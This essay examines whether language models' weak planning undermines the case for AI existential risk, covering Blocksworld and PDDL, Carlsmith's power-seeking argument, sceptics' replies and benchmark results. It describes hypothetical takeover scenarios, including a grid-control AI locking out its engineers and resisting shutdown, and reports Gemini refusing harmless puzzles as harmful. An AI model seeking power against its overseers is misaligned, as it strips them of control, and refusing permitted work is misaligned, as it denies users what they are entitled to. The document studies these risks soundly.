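# Whether weak planning by language models undermines the case for AI existential risk

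## What is planning, and why does it matter to AI takeover?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. For more than half a century, researchers have written programs that do this, mostly for well-defined jobs such as routing trucks, controlling elevators or running a production line.

Planning also plays a part in the case for existential risk from AI, which is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Many writers worry most about takeover, in which AI systems gain power against human wishes and keep it. It seems that an AI system would have to plan a takeover. For years, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, failed planning tests that most people find easy, and some sceptics conclude that fears of a takeover are misplaced.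 Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "planning" means, and planning researchers use the word much more precisely than people debating takeover do.

### The planning problem

The simplest version of the problem is called classical planning. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, defines it as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩ of a domain D, an initial state I and a goal G. A state specifies whether each possible fact, such as "the red block is on the table" or "the hand is empty", is true or false. The domain consists of the possible facts and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects).

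If s is the set of facts that hold now, an action a is available only when prec(a) ⊆ s, and it produces the new state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. Optimal plans are harder to find, and many tests do not require them.

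Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem consists of two files, as described in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The domain file defines the types of object, their possible relations and the actions, and the task file names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In the paper's example, a truck is in Paris and a package has to reach London, so the plan is to load the package, drive and unload. Classical planners, such as the widely used LAMA, find plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. Because the notation is exact, another program can check any proposed plan line by line, without human judgment.

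Blocksworld is the field's stock puzzle. A single hand moves blocks about a table, one at a time, and has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack a block from another block, and stack a block on another. The hand must be empty before it takes a block, and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing sits on it. A block can go on top of another only if that other block is clear too. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

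```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?block)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?block) (clear ?block))
  :effect (and (not (arm-empty)) (not (on-table ?block))
               (not (clear ?block)) (holding ?block)))
```

The term `?block` stands for any block, and the effects that begin with `not` are the delete effects.

In an example with three blocks, C starts on A, B is by itself on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

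The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and the solution is to do some of the work for the first part, switch to the second, and then return to the first. Completing the first part takes four legal moves: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, and stack A on B. The fifth move is to pick up B so that it can go on C, but a checker rejects this move because A is on top of B. A plan that stops after the fourth move is legal but doesn't reach the goal, since B is still not on C. Starting with the second part also goes wrong, because B can go straight onto C while C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile.

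| Step | Action | Why the rules allow it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand is empty and C is clear | C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B and C is clear | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | A in the hand |
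| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A and B is clear | A on B on C, the goal |

This problem, known as the Sussman anomaly, defeated planning programs of the early 1970s that finished one subgoal before starting the next. Larger problems also have far more possible arrangements. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Blocksworld has a shortcut, which is to put every block on the table and then build from the bottom up, as the plan above does, but many other domains have no such shortcut.

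A puzzle of this kind covers only part of what people ordinarily mean by planning. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, divide planning into two parts. The first is learning which actions exist and what they do. The second is choosing suitable actions and ordering them so that none interferes with another. Classical planning problems supply the first part and test the second. Language models have an advantage on the first part because they have absorbed a great deal about the world from their training text. They did badly on the second part in 2023, though the best recent models rival classical planners. Valmeekam and colleagues think that plans for weddings or recipes rarely test the second part, because readers forgive a plan that merely sounds plausible.

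### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, trained to predict text. Developers show it an enormous number of examples and adjust the strength of its connections to improve its predictions. They then train it further by rewarding the outputs they want, such as answers that people prefer or solutions to mathematical problems that a program can check.

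A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, shows the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without such steps answered "sugar cube" and then justified it line by line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose correctly. Considering several candidates and dropping those that fail is similar to what a planner does, which is one reason planning researchers treat reasoning models separately.

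On their own, both kinds of model only produce text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act in the world, see the result and act again. In the arrangement Tarsney (2025) describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the results so that the model can revise the plan. The tools might be a web browser, a store of notes or full control of a computer.

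### Three senses of planning

The debate about takeover uses "planning" for at least three different abilities, and the package for London can serve for all of them.

One kind of planning is solving a formal puzzle. The planner is given the truck, the cities and the three actions. Nothing happens unless the planner does it, and each action has exactly the effects listed in the domain file.

Another is carrying out a long task. Suppose an agent actually has to get the package to London. It must book a driver, fill in customs forms, notice when a form is rejected, and remember on the third day what it was doing on the first. Most of the difficulty is in staying on course and recovering from surprises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, lists this as a separate weakness. Agents lost track of their progress as tasks grew longer, and a pop-up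 advertisement could derail a job. Researchers measure this ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The report's figure for software work was just over two hours. Since then, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

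The last is devising a strategy against opponents. Now someone wants to stop the package, keeps their method secret, and changes tactics when they learn the sender's plans. A fixed list of steps is little use because the effect of each step depends on what the opponent does next. Programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plan against an opponent, but both players can see the whole board and neither can change the rules.

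A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. LAMA can solve truck-and-package puzzles far larger than this one, but it could not book a driver or outwit a thief.

### Why a planner might seek power

The standard argument that AI might take over starts from the observation that power helps with almost anything. A switched-off agent cannot finish its task, and money, computing power and influence make most tasks easier. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave this idea its best-known form, called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same intermediate things. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adopts Bostrom's list of these things: staying in existence, preventing changes to one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring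 resources.

A toy calculation shows why agents with different goals might tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent prefers one of four outcomes, and an observer considers each equally likely to be its favourite. The agent reaches a fork where the left branch leads to one outcome for certain, and the right branch leads to a second fork where it can choose among the other three. Its favourite lies to the right with probability 3/4, so most possible agents turn right. The calculation does not apply to an agent that cannot see past the first fork, which illustrates why planning matters to the argument.

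Tarsney works out a general version, with randomly drawn goals and trees of choices and chance events, and finds that power is a convergent goal in a real sense. But in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the result is of limited use for predicting what the agent will do. It is more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

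Carlsmith also cites some modest experimental evidence from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the barricade, and the hiders then learned to lock up the ramp first. The players learned to take control of useful objects without being rewarded for doing so. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how far they planned, and OpenAI was not trying to discourage this behavior.

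Tarsney names two further premises needed to reach catastrophe: that developers will find it hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it, and that an agent with superhuman abilities which values power would endanger humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument runs into trouble earlier. Even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, and the claim that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is far stronger still. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter as well. The objection is serious, but it concerns what capable agents would want, so it does not depend on how well AI systems plan.

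### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith sets out which systems the argument is about by means of three conditions.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. It doesn't have to match humans at every task.

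A system has the second property, agentic planning, if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and chooses those plans using some model of how the world works. Carlsmith's central examples are a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, and one who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. Because the definition requires execution, a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify by doing so, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own. The system need not contain an explicit formula for its goal, plan on every occasion or have long-term aims, and it may consist of many parts, none of which plans. It only has to come close enough to choosing actions for their predicted results that people can forecast its behaviour by assuming it does so.

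Strategic awareness requires that the models a system plans with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power" over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo counts as an agentic planner but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

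Carlsmith's argument runs as follows. By 2070, people will be able to build systems that meet all three conditions, and will have strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems will seek power and cause great damage. Their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

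Planning is part of the definition of the dangerous system in arguments about AI takeover. People also have an incentive to build systems that plan, because running a company or a series of experiments seems to require planning. Carlsmith expects people to build such systems mainly because they are useful. This expectation calls for some caution, since past claims that a machine would need some human ability to do a given task have often been wrong.

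Planning's most important role is to connect a faulty goal with the pursuit of power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid whose faulty objective leads it, in certain storms, to supply town A and cut off town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the engineers can step in and fix the problem. The situation changes if the system works out that it could serve town A better by stealing computing power or locking out the engineers, and does so. To get that far, it must work out how control over people and machines would advance its goal. To succeed, it must then carry out its plan while the engineers, and eventually everyone else, try to stop it, which requires planning in the second and third senses. Carlsmith has since added that the system's goals must also extend far enough into the future to make a takeover worthwhile.

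## What is the argument from weak planning, and who makes it?

The argument from weak planning is that language models fail simple planning tests, so they cannot plan and therefore pose no existential threat. It assumes that a takeover requires planning, as Carlsmith's definition of the dangerous system implies. Few sceptics make the whole argument. Some cite the failed tests without concluding that the models pose no existential threat, while others reach that conclusion from a different weakness, such as an inability to tell what is true.

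### Saba's argument

Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, makes the argument most explicitly in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* He wrote the essay after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, and addresses it to an imaginary aunt frightened by the news.

Saba begins by narrowing the idea of danger. A hurricane causes damage, and people can do harm with a knife or with nuclear energy, but those who fear superintelligent AI fear something that itself decides to do harm. Saba then supposes that some entity E is dangerous in this sense, and reasons roughly as follows:

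1. To achieve its goal of causing harm, E must devise a plan.
2. The plan consists of subgoals, g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ.
3. Before E moves on to g₂, it must know that it has accomplished g₁.
4. To know that, it must know what is true now that was not true before.
5. A language model cannot decide what is true and what is not.
6. So a language model cannot be E.

In the Blocksworld example, E would have to know that C was on the table before it reached for B.

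The argument depends on the fifth step, and Saba cites no test scores to support it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a language model could devise a plan, but he argues that it could not tell whether the plan was working. He says a language model has no means of deciding which parts of the text it takes in are true, and since it "only computes multiplication and weighted addition", he thinks it makes no sense to speak of it knowing anything. He expects larger models to have the same problem, because he traces it to the design of neural networks and the way developers train them. He accepts that people might come to harm by trusting language models' output, but says the models "on their own are harmless".

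The third and fifth steps involve different kinds of knowledge, which is a problem for the argument. To move from one subgoal to the next, E's behavior only has to depend, fairly reliably, on whether the first subgoal has been reached. A thermostat switches the heating off when the room is warm enough, and a classical planner checks whether a subgoal holds in its record of the current state, though neither has beliefs. When Saba defends the fifth step, he denies that language models have a mental state of knowing, which is much richer than this kind of dependence. Language models could lack that state and still keep track of where they are in a plan.

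The argument also proves too much, because steps 2 to 5 don't depend on the goal being harmful. If the reasoning worked, no language model could finish any job with several stages. Yet agents now complete many multi-stage software tasks that would take a skilled person hours. They can check whether a step worked much as a programmer does, by running the code and reading the result. Saba has in mind a "passive" model that gets no such feedback.

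A weaker version of the fifth step is more plausible: language models can often tell whether a subgoal is complete, but they make too many mistakes to get through a long plan. Agents do lose track of their progress. But reliability is a matter of degree, and small gains in it can make long plans much more likely to succeed. If errors are independent, a system that judges each subgoal correctly 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting through twenty of them without an error. At 99%, the chance is about 82%, and a system that catches some of its own mistakes will do better still. Only measurement can settle this version of Saba's premise, and the answer may change with each new model.

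### From failed tests to rogue AI

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, connected planning tests with rogue AI more directly, though as a joke. In a 2023 column for CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, he writes that GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of Blocksworld problems, and that its performance fell sharply when the names of the actions and objects were disguised. The results came at the height of public anxiety about existential risk, and he and his colleagues remarked that if GPT-4 ever goes rogue, "you can stymie it by throwing it a simple planning problem".

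Kambhampati calls this "tongue-in-cheek". His serious claim is that the studies never showed GPT-4 producing executable plans on its own. He also recommends combining language models with programs that find or check plans, so he apparently did not think the weakness would prevent people from building systems that plan.

Still, a sceptic could make a serious point out of the joke. A rogue system could ignore a puzzle someone gave it, but it would run into planning problems of its own. The sceptic could argue that a system that cannot put a few blocks in order could not plan the stages of a coup. I suspect much of the argument's appeal comes from this comparison between an easy task and a very hard one.

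The computer scientist and author Cal Newport took the failed tests more seriously in a March 2024 essay. He lists several problems that GPT-4 failed to solve. In one, Microsoft researchers gave it the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change a single number on the left so that the total became 106. The solution is to change the 4 to a 6. In another, it had to write a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order. It opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so the last line had to be "Crowd the across voice his heard I". GPT-4 also struggled with stacking blocks and scheduling shipments.

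According to Newport, all these tasks require a system to simulate the future. A poet who knows that the last line must reverse the first, for example, will choose a first line that makes sense backwards. Newport concludes that language models can never truly plan, however large they become, because of the way they are built. He thus agrees with the sceptics about planning, but he rejects the conclusion they draw about risk. When he asks whether we are therefore safe from a real HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, he answers "Not necessarily", because other kinds of program can simulate the future and researchers are combining them with language models.

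Newport has since become more dismissive of catastrophe. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. Further technical innovations would be needed, which he does not specify but which may include planning. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

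### Weaknesses related to planning

As developers enlarged language models, the models seemed to acquire abilities that nobody had trained them to have. If reasoning and planning could appear in this way, perhaps something dangerous could too. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argues that these "emergent" abilities can be explained by memory, skill with language, and in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the user's request. He therefore sees no sign of reasoning that emerged on its own. Since the models need clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, he concludes that they pose no existential threat. He allows that a completely different technology might pose one, but sees no indication that this is likely.

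If he is right, we have less reason to fear that models will suddenly gain an ability nobody intended. But developers now deliberately train models to reason, and we cannot learn how far that training can go from a finding about what emerges without it. A system that depends on instructions can also still be dangerous. In Carlsmith's example, the AI system that runs an electrical grid has an objective that its designers gave it, and the danger comes from how it pursues that objective.

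Noah Smith, an economics writer, hardly mentions planning in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a post on his blog Noahpinion. He lists ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, asks how a chatbot could cause each one, and finds "no plausible mechanism". Chatbots, he argues, only talk, and only when someone prompts them. They cannot break into a bank unless engineers build them to do so. In his view, they might teach a terrorist to make a weapon, but so would a determined search of the literature. They might also talk people into destroying themselves, but he argues that cults and despots already do that, and that a chatbot's early attempts would put everyone on guard.

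This argument is about what a system is connected to. A brilliant planner that could only talk would face the same obstacles, although it would presumably be better at using talk to get around them. Jerry Kaplan, who calls talk of extinction "complete and absolute nonsense", makes a similar distinction in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and treats agents as a separate case.

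Smith has since changed his mind about much of this. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years later, he still thinks he was probably right about the chatbots of early 2023, but he missed that language models could also write computer code with little human involvement. He now worries most about a terrorist who gets an AI system to design deadly viruses and hack into laboratories that can make them. In that scenario a human supplies the goal and the overall plan, so Smith's worry would apply even if AI systems remained poor strategists.

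Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, makes weak planning a main part of his case against AI existential risk. In October 2024, as TechSpot reported, he called the idea that AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity "complete B.S." and said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He proposes to address these weaknesses with world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change when they act. He expects world models to bring the next breakthrough in AI, so the weaknesses of language models cannot be his only reason for confidence about the future. In Seoul in October 2026, he also argued that better system design and safety work can keep the risks under control, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

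### The debate of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The essays that followed show that little of the current scepticism depends on planning tests. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the real counter-argument concerns how the industry frames the debate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that he does not believe machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon. He also denies that they are superintelligent yet, though he says this is "presumably true eventually". Even if machines had both the motive and the intelligence, he says, someone would still have to explain how these would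 lead to the death of every human being.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus also argues that language models do not form stable internal pictures of a situation and update them as events unfold. He finds that they make mistakes even in chess, whose rules have long stayed the same. A planner with this defect would struggle, because it has to know what each of its actions will change. But given his concession about superintelligence, Marcus cannot treat the defect as a permanent safeguard.

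The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous". One of his arguments is more general than the argument from weak planning and could support it. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it must learn about the world through observation and experiment. If so, skill with language does not guarantee skill at planning, and even a superb planner could not work out a takeover by thought alone, because it would have to learn by trial how people and institutions respond.

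In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, answers by describing failures that later models overcame. He recalls that early models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing in such ways, but GPT-4 solved the problem easily. By Alexander's account, an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. He says progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just short of human ability. He observes that across generations, models that are better at translation are also better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training.

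Alexander's history is good evidence against treating any particular failure as permanent, but weaker evidence that models will get better at strategy against opponents. Developers can check a model's answers when it counts trophies or solves equations, and we cannot assume that progress on such tasks will carry over to deceiving a government. Abilities tend to rise together, which makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. Pinker, however, has not identified a problem that matters for takeover and that machines will remain bad at.

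### The argument in five premises

None of these writers defends the full argument from weak planning. It is easy enough to assemble, though, and putting it in numbered form shows how much it assumes:

1. Language models fail planning tests.
2. Failing these tests shows that they cannot plan.
3. A takeover requires planning by the AI.
4. The weakness will last.
5. No other route from AI to catastrophe is existential.

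Therefore, language models pose no existential threat, now or in the future.

Premises 1 and 2 establish that today's models cannot plan, and premise 3 adds that they therefore cannot take over. Premise 4 extends this to later models. The argument also needs premise 5 because a catastrophe need not be a takeover. Smith's terrorist could cause one using a model that does no planning, so the conclusion follows only if such an attack could neither wipe out humanity nor permanently end humanity's control over its future.

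The first premise was true of GPT-4 but is doubtful for the best recent models, which rival classical planners. Many sceptics accept the third premise, as do the people they criticize, including Carlsmith.

Premise 2 needs more defence than it usually gets. A system that solves 30% of the problems is unreliable, but that doesn't mean it can't plan, especially if it can check its answers and try again. More importantly, "plan" has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. The tests mostly involve formal puzzles, whereas a takeover would involve long tasks and strategy against opponents.

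The comparison between stacking blocks and staging a coup rests on the assumption that whoever fails at the easy task will surely fail at the hard one. This is usually true of people, but machines do not acquire abilities in the order that people do. LeCun made this point himself in Seoul, as 金融界 reported, when he said that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Smith similarly warned in his 2023 post that we hear a fluent chatbot and assume it has the rest of human intelligence, as we see a hand in a sleeve and assume there is an arm. By the same reasoning, we should be careful about inferring from one missing ability that a machine lacks the rest.

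Premise 4 can be about language models or about AI in general. If it is only about language models, so is the conclusion, and another kind of AI system might still take over. Tayyar Madabushi allows for that possibility, and LeCun is counting on new kinds of system to plan better. To show that AI as a whole poses no existential threat, a sceptic would have to argue that no one will build a capable planner by any method.

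### Three strengths of the argument

Sceptics draw conclusions from weak planning, some stronger than others, and each conclusion needs different premises. In the table, "harmless" and "dangerous" refer only to existential catastrophe.

| Premise | Today's models are harmless | Language models never will be dangerous | Planning failures are some evidence of lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models fail planning tests | Needed for today's models | Needed, unless theory shows that they cannot plan | Needed |
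| 2. Failure shows they cannot plan | Needed | Needed, unless theory shows it | Failure need only make weak planning more likely |
| 3. Takeover requires planning by the AI | Needed | Needed | Planning need only make takeover easier |
| 4. The weakness will last | Not needed | Needed for every future language model | The weakness need only have some chance of lasting |
| 5. No other route is existential | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

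The claim that today's models are harmless is the easier of the two categorical claims to defend, because it involves no prediction. The usual reply is that few people ever feared current chatbots. Smith conceded as much in 2023, writing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning of AI doom, would not say that the products then on sale were the superintelligences that will destroy us. One reader commented that the post was attacking a "strawman position". Another wrote that language models worry people because they show how fast AI is advancing and how hard it is to control.

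More recent warnings are also about future AI. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two fear AI that is smarter than humans at everything, which companies are now trying to build. Alexander's case against Pinker is about future models, and Carlsmith wrote about systems that people might build by 2070.

This reply succeeds against anyone who infers "AI will not take over" from "GPT-4 cannot plan". The first claim still matters, because if current models cannot take over, developers have some time to study them and make mistakes, though it is unclear how much. Marcus reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, so the systems Hubinger fears may not be far off. People who make this reply also have to show that future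 systems will have abilities that present ones lack.

Saba makes the much bolder claim that language models will never be dangerous. Failed tests cannot establish this, because the next model may pass, so the claim needs an explanation of why no language model could plan. Newport offers one, but then points out that engineers can attach a planning program to a language model. A sceptic might answer that the combination is no longer a language model. That would make the claim true only by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about what companies will build.

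The modest version treats planning failures as some evidence of lower risk, and it survives most of the objections to the other two versions. It does not need premise 5, because lowering the chance of takeover lowers the total risk even if other routes remain open, provided that those routes do not become more likely as a result. The sceptic needs only that the failures are more probable if the risk is low than if it is high. But a person who worried less about takeover when GPT-4 failed at Blocksworld should, other things being equal, worry more when later models succeed.

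## How well do language models plan on standard tests?

The first premise of the argument from weak planning is that language models fail planning tests. The evidence for this comes largely from Kambhampati's group, which began testing OpenAI's GPT-3 in the summer of 2022, when most claims about language models' ability to plan were based on anecdotes. Scores have since risen so much that a result is hard to interpret without its date.

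### PlanBench and GPT-4

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because answers to everyday questions don't show whether a model is planning or remembering. A model that writes a sensible plan for a birthday party may be drawing on similar plans in its training data. PlanBench uses the kind of problem used in the International Planning Competition. One program generates a random problem in PDDL and translates it into English. The model receives the rules, one solved example and the new problem, and writes a plan. Another program translates the plan back into PDDL and checks every step. It accepts any valid plan, even an inefficient one. In one example, GPT-4 got full credit for a plan that took six steps instead of four because it needlessly lifted a red block off a blue one.

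PlanBench's main test consists of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 steps to solve. GPT-4 solved 206 of them (34.3%), and a version of GPT-3 solved 41 (6.8%). PlanBench also tests related skills, such as predicting how the blocks will be arranged after a given list of legal actions. GPT-4 was right only 31.8% of the time on this task, even though it did not have to choose any actions. It apparently lost track of the blocks so often that it would have struggled to plan even if it had been good at choosing what to do next.

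To test whether GPT-4 was planning or remembering, the group also obfuscated the problems by replacing the names of objects, relations and actions with misleading words or random strings. The logic stayed the same, so the change makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading names when given a worked example, and only one without an example.

In his CACM column, Kambhampati takes this as a sign of "approximate retrieval", meaning that the model produces something similar to solutions it has seen without working anything out. He compares it to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to answer well may have shown some analytical skill, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

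Misleading names could confuse even a system that can plan, much as they would confuse a person. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, partly tested this by adding a key that translated the disguised names back into ordinary ones. Language models translate well, so a model that could solve Blocksworld problems should have used the key and done about as well as it did with ordinary names. GPT-4 scored only 10%, which is fairly good evidence that its score on the ordinary problems depended on familiar wording.

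Larger models did not help much. By September 2024, the best conventional language model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no conventional language model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to the disguised problems with refusals that described answering as harmful.

### The first reasoning model

That month OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, and within a week Valmeekam and colleagues had run it on the same problems. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary ones (587 of 600), 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. The group had only just created the random version, so o1-preview could hardly have memorised it. Earlier models had scored zero on that version.

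The group had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but it concluded that o1 was a different kind of system, which it called an approximate reasoner. So by the autumn of 2024, the researchers who had reported the best-known planning failures no longer thought those failures applied to every language model.

They also wrote 110 longer problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. On these, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, mostly those that took fewer than 28 steps. This may understate what the model could do, because it seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, the short chunks of text in which it works through a problem before answering, and so could not think for longer as the problems got harder.

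o1-preview did worse on impossible problems. Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 Blocksworld problems and added a condition that made each goal unreachable. The model correctly called 27% of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19%, and wrote out a full plan that could not work for the remaining 54%. When the problems used random names, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable ones and also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. This was still some progress, since earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible. But a planner that makes these errors is hard to rely on when the user needs to know whether a plan exists. Their example is someone who wants to confirm that no plan of attack against a computer network exists.

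o1-preview was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on the ordinary version.

In a fuller study that October, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on problems beyond Blocksworld. In Logistics, where trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities, o1 solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the obfuscated ones. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, it solved 12.7%. The player cannot pull boxes back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a misplaced block in Blocksworld can always be moved again. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*,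 Valmeekam et al. (2025) added DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and found that other ways of using extra computation worked as well as o1 for the same money.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a team at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models had a more basic limit. The team used four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time. One was Blocksworld. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two colours of checkers swap places along a row. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

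On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and every model scored close to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which takes 255.

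More surprisingly, as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. They also failed at about the same point even when the researchers put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues thought this might be a fundamental barrier to general reasoning, though they acknowledged that their puzzles covered a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

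Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. The reply, which Lawsen wrote mostly with the model Claude Opus, is right about River Crossing. The Apple team used a boat with three seats for every puzzle with more than three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that N pairs can cross in a boat with k seats only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With three seats the limit is five pairs, so the puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, and the scores of zero on them don't measure the models' ability.

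Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but does not say how often they did so, and o1-preview's record on impossible problems gives reason to doubt that it was common. The error also does not affect one of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed to get three pairs across in a two-seat boat, which can be done in 11 moves. In River Crossing, it could produce only about four correct moves before its first mistake.

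Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. A move in Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for a solution with 12 or perhaps 13 disks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they ran out of room, and suggests that they chose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some unfinished lists of moves, but it does not explain mistakes early in a list, such as the one Claude 3.7 Sonnet made before its 50th move with 12 disks.

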